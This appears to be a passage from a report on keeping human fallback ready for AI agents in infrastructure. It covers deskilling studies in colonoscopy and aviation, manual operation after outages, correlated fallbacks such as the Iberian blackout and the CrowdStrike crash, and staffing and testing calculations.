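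Few organisations seem ready to hand control from an agent to people and back. Faye (2026), in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*, reports on a survey of 25 technology and security leaders. None of the 19 with agents in production let them take high-risk actions without human involvement, but only four of the 25 had tested an incident involving AI or an agent. Eleven said they could not fully reconstruct what agents had done across systems. The sample is small, but these weaknesses matter because restoring an agent does not undo the transactions it already made or the work that other systems based on them.

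The backlog needs its own plan. If B items are waiting, a new ones arrive each hour and staff and agent together can complete s an hour, clearing the backlog takes

B / (s − a) hours

With 300 requests waiting, 60 arriving each hour and a capacity of 100 an hour, clearing the backlog takes seven and a half hours. An agent could work much faster, but people may be unable to check its output at that speed, so s should be the rate at which they can review it. Staff should sort the backlog by urgency and remove requests that have expired or that someone has already handled by phone. Otherwise the agent may spend its first hours back in service carrying out instructions that nobody wants any more.

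## Keeping people able to work without the AI

Handing a process to a person works only if that person can still run it. *Manual readiness* means having the people, skills, tools and information to run a service without the AI, and an organisation can lose it in three ways. Experienced staff may lose their skills because the AI now does the work, an effect researchers call *deskilling*. New staff may never learn those skills because the AI was already doing the work when they arrived. The organisation may also cut so many jobs, or remove so much equipment, that the remaining skilled staff cannot do the work at the scale required.

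A utility that relies on an agent could have one dispatcher who has not planned a switching sequence for two years, another who joined last spring and has never planned one, and a night shift of one dispatcher instead of the previous four. Refresher training would help the first dispatcher, but it would not replace the three missing from the night shift. Deskilling also matters while the agent is running, because a dispatcher who is out of practice makes more mistakes on the questions the agent escalates.

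### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Machine-learning software can mark suspected polyps on the screen as the camera moves, but it is not an agent, because the doctor steers the camera and decides what to remove. Hospitals judge doctors by their *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

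*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. For a separate trial, the software then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. In the three months before the software arrived, 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors had an average of more than 27 years' experience.

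With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of 734 patients. That was more than they found without it in the same months but less than before it was introduced, though the second gap could be chance. It is also unclear whether patients were harmed. The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination both before and after the AI was introduced, and they found six cancers before and eight after.

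The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have been more hurried, or the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to test the first explanation. After adjusting for the patients' age and sex, the researchers still found that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they were initially highest, which may partly be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

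The study drew several letters, and Budzyń and two co-authors described it in their reply as hypothesis-generating. One letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), has the same title as the study and calls the change *skill reallocation*. In this view, doctors who can rely on the software to spot polyps shift their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. That is plausible, but the study did not measure those tasks. The distinction matters little for fallback, because when the software fails, the patient needs a doctor who can find polyps without it.

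Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The clinics counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes below, not the levels, are comparable between countries.

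| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (AI still in use on other days) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (AI removed) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced (AI removed) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The study could still have missed a real loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends to a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Those doctors also gained nothing from using the AI. If they mostly ignored it, they had little reason to lose skill.

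Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the Polish figure is more relevant to an unplanned outage, when doctors will have been using the AI the day before. Most of the Norwegian doctors did a hundred or more examinations after the AI was removed, so a dip in the first week would barely show in their averages.

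The other study fits this explanation less well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 examinations over three years at one Japanese centre, which had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. AI therefore stayed in use throughout, as in Poland, yet detection without it did not decline. Doctors who had started with high detection rates even continued to improve. But three years is long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss, and according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and was not randomised either. A short-term loss is possible, but the three studies together do not establish it.

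There is less evidence on whether new doctors learn the skill at all. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who trained without it. The study compared only six doctors, so individual talent could explain the result. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so they had already learned to search without help. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees who have not yet learned this might learn to look for the software's marks instead of for polyps.

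### Pilots keep their hands but lose the plot

Cockpit automation is conventional software, but airlines have used it long enough to show how it affects pilots over a whole career. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator at NASA for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, nearly three quarters of them in aircraft whose computer handled navigation. The researchers removed different parts of the automation and counted the errors large enough to matter in service.

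| Task | Automation removed | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Holding course on arrival | Autopilot and steering guidance | 1 of 48 |
| Holding altitude on arrival | Autopilot and steering guidance | 5 of 48 |
| Reaching a radio beacon | Navigation computer | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | Navigation computer | 4 of 16 |
| Recognising the point at which to abandon the landing | Navigation computer | 7 of 16 |
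| Flying the correct heading after abandoning it | Navigation computer | 6 of 16 |

Only two of the pilots ever practised flying with both the autopilot and steering guidance off, yet most could still do it. They were worse at navigation. They could operate the old radio equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next, and only one completed the route without a mistake.

The researchers also introduced instrument faults and disabled the alerts for them. The pilots noticed the faults easily but had trouble diagnosing them. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but only 11 checked another altimeter and 12 strayed from their altitude. When the researchers blocked the airspeed probes, much as ice probably did on Air France 447, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

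Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that people keep their thinking skills if they follow what the automation is doing and lose them otherwise. The correlation could also arise because less careful pilots let their minds wander more. Nobody had tested these 16 pilots earlier in their careers, so the study shows which skills were weak but not how much of each they had lost. But a classic experiment from 1971 supports the general pattern. After four months without flying, the pilots in it had kept their hand-eye skills but had lost much of their ability to recall procedures and recognise abnormal situations.

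Hand-flying skill also fades, though it takes fine measurement to detect. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) measured how far 126 airline pilots deviated from the ideal path when flying an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did, so years of service are a poor guarantee that someone can still take over.

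*Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, compared pilots who were flying regularly with others who had stopped for 6 to 24 months. Gathering information, combining it and making estimates seemed to suffer more than planning and communication. The pilots were also prone to forget how the autopilot and the navigation computer work together. These results are tentative because each of the three groups had eight pilots, and they concern time away from the job rather than the effects of automation. Still, they suggest that a dispatcher returning after a long absence would need to relearn the agent's controls as well as the grid's.

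### Radiology, finance and control rooms

There is little evidence elsewhere. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for studies of how clinicians perform without AI after having used it, and found direct evidence only in the Polish colonoscopy study. Experiments in radiology address a related problem. In one that Budzyń and colleagues cite, people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. That is a change in effort, which might disappear once they know they will have no AI support, whereas a lost skill would take longer to return.

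The closest evidence in finance is a 2023 case study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of an accounting company whose staff lost skills over many years as conventional software did more of their work. A study of one company cannot show how common this is. A utility could use the awareness scores from control-room simulator training to compare operators who rely heavily on automation with those who don't, which Fallon does not do. It should make this comparison before it introduces an agent, because otherwise it will have no baseline.

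### What running by hand takes

On 23 December 2015, attackers who had broken into three regional electricity companies in Ukraine opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and overwrote the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so dispatchers could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours, but workers at some sites were still operating breakers by hand more than two months later.

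No AI was involved, and a failed agent would rarely leave such damage. But the recovery shows that manual operation depends on breakers with manual controls, enough crews who know how to use them, vehicles to get the crews there and some way to coordinate them. A utility that had replaced its local controls with remote ones, or had cut its field crews because remote switching made them seem unnecessary, would have taken longer to recover, however skilled its dispatchers were.

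Hospitals have had more practice, because ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until it pays, regularly forces them to work on paper. After an attack in October 2020, the University of Vermont Medical Center went without its electronic records for about four weeks. The phones failed too, so staff bought walkie-talkies. The attack cost the hospital more than $50 million. A doctor who qualified after hospitals adopted electronic records may never have written a drug order on paper, and would have to learn how during an outage, while treating patients.

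Some patients probably die when ransomware hits a hospital. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay matched ransomware attacks on American hospitals with claims from Medicare, the public health insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. In the first week of an attack, hospitals treated 17 to 25 percent fewer Medicare patients. Among those already in hospital when the attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. The researchers estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients.

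It was a good choice to study patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, because hospitals under attack often send ambulances elsewhere, which changes the mix of patients who arrive later. The estimate still rests on a small number of attacks and leaves out most younger patients. It is much better evidence than surveys, because the people answering may not have known whether death rates rose. In a 2021 Ponemon Institute survey, for example, more than a fifth of the health organisations hit by ransomware reported higher death rates. Both figures are closer to an upper limit on the harm from losing one AI system, because ransomware can take away laboratory results, scans, drug records and phones together, whereas a hospital that loses only an agent still has its records.

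Even a mild failure needs enough people. At Khuhro's estimate of 40 hours, reviewing a day of California's outage requests by hand would take five analysts working eight-hour shifts. Some of that work could wait. If W is the hours of work, f the share that cannot wait, h the length of a shift and a the chance that a given person is available at short notice, the operator needs a list of about

N = (W × f) / (h × a)

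people. With half of the requests urgent and a 60 percent chance of reaching each analyst, N = (40 × 0.5) / (8 × 0.6) ≈ 4.2, so the list needs at least five names. That is enough only on an average night, and a cautious operator would add a few more. The calculation also assumes that everyone works at the old speed, which people who have not done the job for a year probably won't.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

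To counter deskilling, Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice without the AI, either in routine work or in simulation, and Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest the same for trainees. After the Polish centres introduced AI, they did 47 percent of their examinations without it, far more than any practice schedule would demand, but detection in those examinations still fell. In Japan, half of the rooms had no AI and detection held up. If the Polish effect is real, time without the AI is not enough by itself, and feedback on what the doctor missed may matter more.

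Practicing without the AI also puts some patients at risk. In the Polish data, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas was 2.9 percentage points lower when the AI was off, so doctors would miss every adenoma in about three more patients per 100 practice examinations. A hospital may accept that risk to protect many more patients during an outage, but it should be able to explain the decision.

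What people practise matters as much as how often. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots sometimes turned off the autopilot but left on the steering guidance, which told them how to move the controls. Casner and colleagues think this is probably not enough even to maintain the habit of scanning instruments. Similarly, a dispatcher who carries out the agent's switching plan by hand practises operating the controls but not planning. To keep the planning skill, which fades faster, the dispatcher has to draw up the plan, and can then compare it with the agent's.

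Staff also need to know that practice won't count against them. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear triggering alerts from the flight-monitoring system. An operator that measures everyone against the agent's speed would discourage practice in the same way. As another approach, *Flying the Needles* suggests letting long-haul pilots fly short-haul routes more often. A hospital group could likewise rotate staff through a site that does not use the AI.

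Simulators let people practise handling failures that nobody would cause on a live grid or with a real patient. US rules already require airline pilots to train in manual flight, according to a working paper for ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. But in Casner's study, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their regular training did no better than the others when the instruments failed. The researchers suspect that such training covers a few familiar failures, so pilots learn those cases rather than how to diagnose. Most pilots in the survey that Halldale reports also considered simulators insufficient without practice on real flights.

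The simulator course that Fallon describes for grid operators tries to teach diagnosis directly. Over 12 hours, operators first work through an event without guidance. They then learn to assess a situation, draw conclusions and choose an action, before facing a final case together. Trainers check whether the operators found the relevant information and recognised their own assumptions. Starting with an unguided exercise is sensible because it gives the trainers a baseline for the final case. They would have to repeat the test some months later to find out whether the skill lasts.

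Another option is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. A radiologist would record a finding before opening the software's. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think first reduced their reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, although participants liked it less. The experiment tested reliance during the task, but not whether skills last. Even so, deciding first gives people practice on every case and produces a record of how well they do unaided, while every patient still gets the AI's help. It takes time, so an operator might require it for one case in ten. It cannot work where the AI's answer appears live, as the marks do during a colonoscopy.

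Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. This is good advice, but it requires many examinations. A hospital would need about 820 in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The whole Polish study had fewer than that in either period. An audit can therefore detect a problem across a group of hospitals, but it will seldom identify which doctor needs training. Simulated cases, where the trainer knows the right answer, can identify that doctor with far fewer attempts.

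The evidence for keeping paper forms and offline records comes from experience rather than trials. In a hospital, a computer that saves each ward's medication list every hour and works without the network would let nurses keep working from recent information. Grid operators need printed network diagrams, phone numbers and switching procedures. These have to be current, because a diagram that leaves out a new line could lead a crew to make a dangerous connection. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend clear written procedures for all operations, including those that involve AI. An organisation that can't go a day without these records should make a named person responsible for updating them.

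Of these remedies, only minimum staffing deals directly with having too few people. No study seems to have tested how large the minimum should be, so an operator has to calculate it, as with the outage requests above, and then check the number in drills.

### A reserve of critical workers

No single employer can keep a profession alive by retaining a few extra people. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary for the American research institute RAND, Price (2026) proposes state and federal programmes to train people, preserve knowledge and retain essential skills. Price compares these programmes to building a reserve force.

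The argument depends on uncertainty about when automation will arrive. If people expect AI to take over an occupation, students will not spend years and thousands of dollars qualifying for it, and employers and governments may stop training them. If the AI then arrives late or fails, there will be too few people to do the work. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and Price notes that the advice looked premature a decade later. If medical schools had followed it, hospitals would now be short of radiologists, who take many years to train.

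Price's main example is COBOL, a programming language that many government systems still use but that introductory courses rarely teach. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, 24 million American workers lost their jobs, and state unemployment systems could not handle the load. States had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep payments running.

The example shows that a skill can become scarce while a critical service still depends on it, but as Price acknowledges, the states could have modernised the systems instead. COBOL was also an easy case for a reserve, because the old programs had changed little and the retired programmers' knowledge still applied. A dispatcher who retired five years ago would return to a grid with new lines, batteries and solar farms, and the pilot studies suggest that they would struggle most with diagnosis.

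Keeping unused skills is also expensive. If a reserve costs C a year and would prevent harm worth H in an outage, it pays for itself only if the yearly chance of an outage exceeds C / H. A reserve that costs £1 million a year and would prevent £20 million of harm pays for itself only if outages happen more than once every 20 years on average. H is the hardest figure to estimate, because reservists who are out of practice will prevent less harm than the plan assumes.

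If the AI does the job better than people do, keeping people in practice also means that those they treat or serve get less than the best available service. The strength of this objection depends on the comparison. In Poland, AI looked better than the doctors' unaided work in the same months, but no better than their work before AI arrived. In Norway, it clearly helped the less experienced doctors, so their patients would lose more when those doctors practised without it.

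The objection is weakest for urgent work that lives depend on and no simpler machine can do, such as ventilating a patient by hand or restoring a substation after an attack. Those skills are worth keeping even if people almost never use them. But if a backlog of maintenance requests can wait a few days, an operator could reasonably let most of the skill of sorting them lapse, provided that a few people can still recognise the urgent ones.

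## When many systems fall back at once

A fallback that is safe at one site can cause harm when hundreds of sites use it at once. Suppose a 2-megawatt battery disconnects whenever its voltage readings look wrong. One disconnection hardly matters to the grid, but if 400 such batteries disconnect together, the dispatcher loses 800 megawatts, about as much as a large power station supplies.

Several systems can fall back at once because they respond to the same trigger, depend on the same supplier or need help from the same people. Only one of the four cases below involved AI.

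| What the units shared | Case | What they did together | Was AI involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Generators disconnected to protect themselves from high voltage | No, conventional protection |
| Trigger | Flash Crash, May 2010 | Trading programs paused after a sharp fall in prices | No, conventional algorithms |
| Supplier | CrowdStrike failure, July 2024 | Windows computers crashed after a faulty update | No, an ordinary software fault |
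| Human helpers | San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Robotaxis waited for remote staff to answer | Yes, driving software that uses machine learning |

### Generators that protected themselves

On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in about 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found several weaknesses in voltage control and no single cause.

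Generators help hold voltage down by absorbing *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. If the voltage still rises too far, a generator's protection disconnects it to prevent damage. The generator then stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further for its neighbours, and some of them disconnect too. At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation disconnected near Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across several provinces almost immediately afterwards.

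Some of these generators disconnected too early. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel found that some plants disconnected below the voltage the rules required them to tolerate, and others tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts and some generators had to stay connected only up to that level.

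The grid's last line of defence, which disconnects customers when generation runs short and the frequency falls, was also designed for a different fault. It worked as designed but could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. Operators had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but they had to connect it by hand, and about 42 percent of its capacity was still unconnected when the voltage began to rise.

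### Traders that paused

On 6 May 2010 a large sale of stock-index futures in a nervous market helped push their price down by about 5 percent in under five minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* recounts that some firms' trading systems then shut down automatically. Pausing was a reasonable safe state for each firm, which could not tell whether the prices were real. But many of these firms were market makers, and when they withdrew together, some sellers found only placeholder bids as low as a penny. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. But over 98 percent of the shares traded were within 10 percent of their earlier price, according to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*.

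A pause by the futures exchange had the opposite effect. CME Group, the exchange's operator, reports that its system stopped trading for five seconds and that the price then rose almost 4 percent in three minutes. A pause by the exchange stops buying and selling together and gives buyers time to return, whereas a pause by one firm removes its bids while everyone else can still sell.

But the exchange's pause did not cover shares, where the worst trades happened. US exchanges now share a system called Limit Up/Limit Down, which pauses trading in a stock when its price moves too far in a short time, as FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility* explains. These pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 the system produced nearly 1,300 of them in fewer than 500 shares and funds, and traders struggled to price funds whose holdings had stopped trading.

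### Staggering and riding through

German engineers found a shutdown trigger shared by many solar plants before it caused a blackout. Until 2011, solar plants in Germany had to switch off when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz, a sign of too much generation. The German economics ministry's *Grid-related ancillary services* reports that on a sunny day about 9 gigawatts of solar power would have shut down at once. Continental Europe holds about 3 gigawatts of fast reserve for sudden losses.

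If a surplus of 2 gigawatts pushes the frequency to 50.2 hertz and all 9 gigawatts switch off, the surplus becomes a shortage of 7 gigawatts. If engineers instead spread the cut-off points evenly between 50.2 and 51.5 hertz, each rise of 0.1 hertz removes about 0.7 gigawatts. The surplus is then gone by about 50.5 hertz, and the other 7 gigawatts stay connected.

FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) estimated that about 315,000 systems needed a retrofit. One of its options was to set different cut-off points for different types of inverter, the device that connects solar panels to the grid. Newer inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises. Clean Energy Wire reports that this has been mandatory across Europe since 2018 and has helped to steady the grid.

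Staggering worked here because each plant that switched off lowered the frequency, which removed the reason for the next one to switch off. In Spain, however, each disconnection raised the voltage further. Staggered settings might have slowed that cascade and given operators a few more seconds, but would not have stopped it. Before randomising the fallbacks of many agents, an operator should therefore work out whether each fallback relieves its trigger or makes it worse.

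Where disconnecting makes things worse, units need to stay in service for longer. A *ride-through* requirement obliges a unit to keep running through a disturbance of a stated size and length. ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on Continental Europe Region Security* describes a requirement that small generators must be able to stay connected at frequencies between 47.5 and 51.5 hertz. After the Iberian blackout, the expert panel recommended that small solar systems also ride through high voltage, and that generators adjust their reactive power as the voltage changes. Adjusting reactive power matters at least as much, because a generator that only stays connected does little to bring the voltage down.

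Riding through a disturbance exposes the unit to some risk of damage in order to protect the system. An AI agent could ride through by regulating voltage from cross-checked readings for another 30 seconds before dropping to a lower step. That is sensible when the disturbance comes from outside the agent, but it prolongs the harm when the agent is at fault.

Systems can also cause failures by returning to service all at once. After a blackout, operators rebuild the grid from small, fragile sections, and Power Magazine reports that solar plants can bring these down by reconnecting early and without coordination. Similarly, agents that all retry a recovering service in the same second might overload it again, so each should wait a random interval before retrying.

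### One faulty update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its software on Windows computers around the world. The file made the software read memory it should not have, which crashed Windows. Crashing is a defensible response for a single computer, because carrying on with corrupted memory could destroy data. But Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which did not help computers that could no longer start normally. Technicians had to start many of them in Windows' safe mode and delete the file by hand, so one supplier's faulty file also caused a shortage of technicians.

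Jeffrey Tully, Christian Dameff and colleagues at the University of California San Diego measured the effect of the CrowdStrike outage on American hospitals by scanning their networks from the internet. They found disrupted services at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34 percent. More than a fifth of the 1,098 affected services were used directly in patient care, such as those that give staff access to health records. The scan could not show why a service failed, and Microsoft's Azure cloud had a separate outage that night, so CrowdStrike may not have caused every disruption. The scan would also have missed equipment not visible from the internet. The study did not measure whether patients came to harm.

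Suppliers can reduce this risk by updating a small share of machines first. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 percent of those 8.5 million computers and watched them for an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since adopted staged releases for such files.

Staging an update is harder when it closes a security hole, because attackers can exploit the machines that are still waiting for it. This has become harder still now that AI finds such holes quickly. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites a report that bank executives and National Security Agency officials blamed some of the November 2026 outages on rushed patches for flaws that AI had discovered.

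### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may cross, and waits for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these confirmations out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages.

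This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the requests piled up. In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reports few problems in the first hours. At about 5 pm requests rose far above their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and ordinary congestion caused some.

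SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted each stop as a separate car. It also reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waiting for confirmation was the cautious choice for a single car, but many cars waiting at once obstructed the people dealing with the emergency.

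### How fast a queue grows

Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has per car, so nobody outside the company can calculate how close it was to its limit. But the calculation itself is simple. Suppose 400 sites each have an agent that escalates one decision every two hours, and a person needs three minutes to deal with each. The number of people needed is

N = (400 × 0.5 × 3) / 60 = 10

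That assumes they work without a break and that cases arrive evenly. A team of 12 gives some slack, with an average wait of about 40 seconds if cases arrive at random and vary in length, so the service looks well staffed. Then a storm makes every site escalate six times as often.

| | Normal hour | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| New cases per hour | 200 | 1,200 |
| People needed | 10 | 60 |
| Cases 12 people can finish per hour | 240 | 240 |
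| Backlog after one hour | 0 | 960 |

If the team takes cases in order, the backlog becomes dangerous within minutes. A case that arrives four minutes into the storm waits more than fifteen minutes, the limit for the overloaded line in the opening example. A case that arrives at the end of the hour waits four hours. Even if the storm then stops, the team has room for only 40 extra cases an hour, so clearing the backlog takes a whole day.

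Few operators would pay 60 people to be ready for a rare storm, so most have to reduce or sort the requests. *Triage* puts the most urgent first. Twelve people can handle 240 of the storm's 1,200 cases, so triage works here as long as no more than 20 percent are urgent. It also requires sorting the cases correctly, and it is safer to sort them by the time left before harm than by an agent's own rating of how serious its case is. Waymo told the city that it has created a triage system for operational problems.

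Another remedy is to answer many requests with one decision. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their requests. In the storm, the team would keep up if a general instruction settled 80 percent of the cases. The danger is that a mistake in that instruction would affect every case it covers instead of just one.

Waymo has also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. In the example, the backlog grows by 16 cases a minute, so an alert five minutes earlier spares the team a backlog of 80 cases, or 20 minutes of work. Agents could also ask less often when the queue is long, as the cost rule for escalation implies, but they would then act with less confidence in conditions they have rarely met. If a site has a safe state that will last, it is better for agents to move to it than to guess.

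### Depending on a few model providers

An outage at an AI provider can disrupt many systems at once, leaving them all to rely on the same pool of helpers. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that a handful of companies now supply the AI on which infrastructure increasingly relies, and that people will have fewer chances to step in as AI displaces their work.

On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers returned errors for more than ten hours. OpenAI traced the problem to a routine operating-system update that cut many of its servers off from the network. If all 400 agents had relied on that service and it had failed completely, the team of 12 would have faced 400 handovers at once. At an optimistic three minutes per handover, the last site would have waited 100 minutes. Every site therefore needs an automatic fallback that can last at least that long.

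Partial failures are harder to recognise. Suppose each agent calls the model once a minute, a quarter of the calls fail at random, and an agent falls back after three failures in a row. About five of the 400 would fall back every minute, at scattered sites, and each might look like a local fault. Counting fallbacks across all the sites would reveal the pattern.

A second provider helps if the two fail separately. Suppose each is unavailable for 0.5 percent of the year, or about 44 hours. If their outages are independent, both are down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a cause that also stops the other, that rises to about four and a half hours.

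Competing AI services can fail at the same time because their companies may rent the same cloud or depend on the same network services. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, disrupted access to both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. A utility using one as the backup for the other could have lost both. Before paying for a second provider, an operator should ask both providers which cloud regions and network companies they use.

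The backup may also slow down or refuse requests if thousands of customers switch to it in the same minute, so a critical service needs reserved capacity. Models differ in how readily they escalate, so the switch could also send staff many more questions during an outage. Switching to a second provider helps when the first stops responding, but it may not correct an error, because both models might misread the same misleading data in the same way.

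Local models work without an outside connection, and a small one may be enough to keep essential functions going, but sites that use the same model still share a supplier. CrowdStrike's software ran locally on every computer that crashed, and 400 sites that install the same faulty model on the same night would also fail. An operator can limit that risk by updating a few sites at a time and keeping the previous version on each machine. Sites still running the old version can then keep working while engineers repair the others.

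## Testing fallback before an incident

Local models, previous software versions and reserve staff help in an incident only if the service can switch to them. Fallback has five steps, and a failure at any one of them can make the whole fallback fail: a monitor or person detects the fault, control switches away from the AI, a person takes over, people run the service by hand, and the AI goes back into service.

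Suppose an operator tests three of these links separately. Detection works 95 percent of the time, the switch 99 percent and the handover 90 percent. If the links fail independently, the chance that all three work is

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.85

so the fallback fails in about 15 incidents out of 100. The operator gains most by working on the weakest link. Improving the handover from 90 to 95 percent lifts the chain to 89 percent, whereas a perfect switch would add less than one point.

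The assumption of independence matters little here. The chain would work 84 percent of the time if the failures never coincided, and 90 percent if they coincided as often as possible. A bigger problem is that the separate tests may have been easier than a real incident. A dispatcher who succeeds in 90 percent of drills with clean readings may do much worse when the faulty meter that caused the detector's error also feeds the control-room screen. Operators therefore need to test each link alone to find the weak one, and then test the whole chain.

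For the grid agent, tests of the individual links might look like this. The times are based on the fifteen minutes that the overloaded line allows.

| Link | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Feed false readings to the monitors, mixed with unusual but healthy ones | Trigger fires within two minutes on the false readings and stays silent on the healthy ones |
| Switch | Cut the agent's connection in the middle of a task | Equipment goes to its checked settings, and no queued command takes effect later |
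| Hand over | Show a dispatcher a frozen scene and a handover message | Within six minutes, the dispatcher can state the line loads, the unfinished commands and the time left |
| Run manually | Have an ordinary shift run the region through a simulated evening peak | No line exceeds its limit |
| Return | Change several switches by hand, then restart the agent | The agent's records match the real switch positions before it sends any command |

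If the agent itself is supposed to notice trouble, the first test can use paired tasks like AgentAbstain's, which also penalise needless stops.

### Seven methods, from simulator to live service

The table lists the main methods in rough order of realism.

| Method | What it reveals | What it risks | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Errors of logic across thousands of scenarios | False confidence if the model omits something important | No broken limits, including in scenarios the developers never saw |
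| Replay of past incidents | Whether and when the triggers would have fired | Tuning the triggers to old incidents | Triggers leave enough time for a takeover, on incidents not used for tuning |
| Hardware in the loop | Real delays, lost messages and device defaults | Cost, and damage to test equipment | The slowest switch is faster than the safety calculation assumes |
| Running the AI without authority | Disagreements between the AI and operators in normal work | Operators start to rely on it, or a wrong setting gives it real control | Engineers can explain every serious disagreement, and no command gets through |
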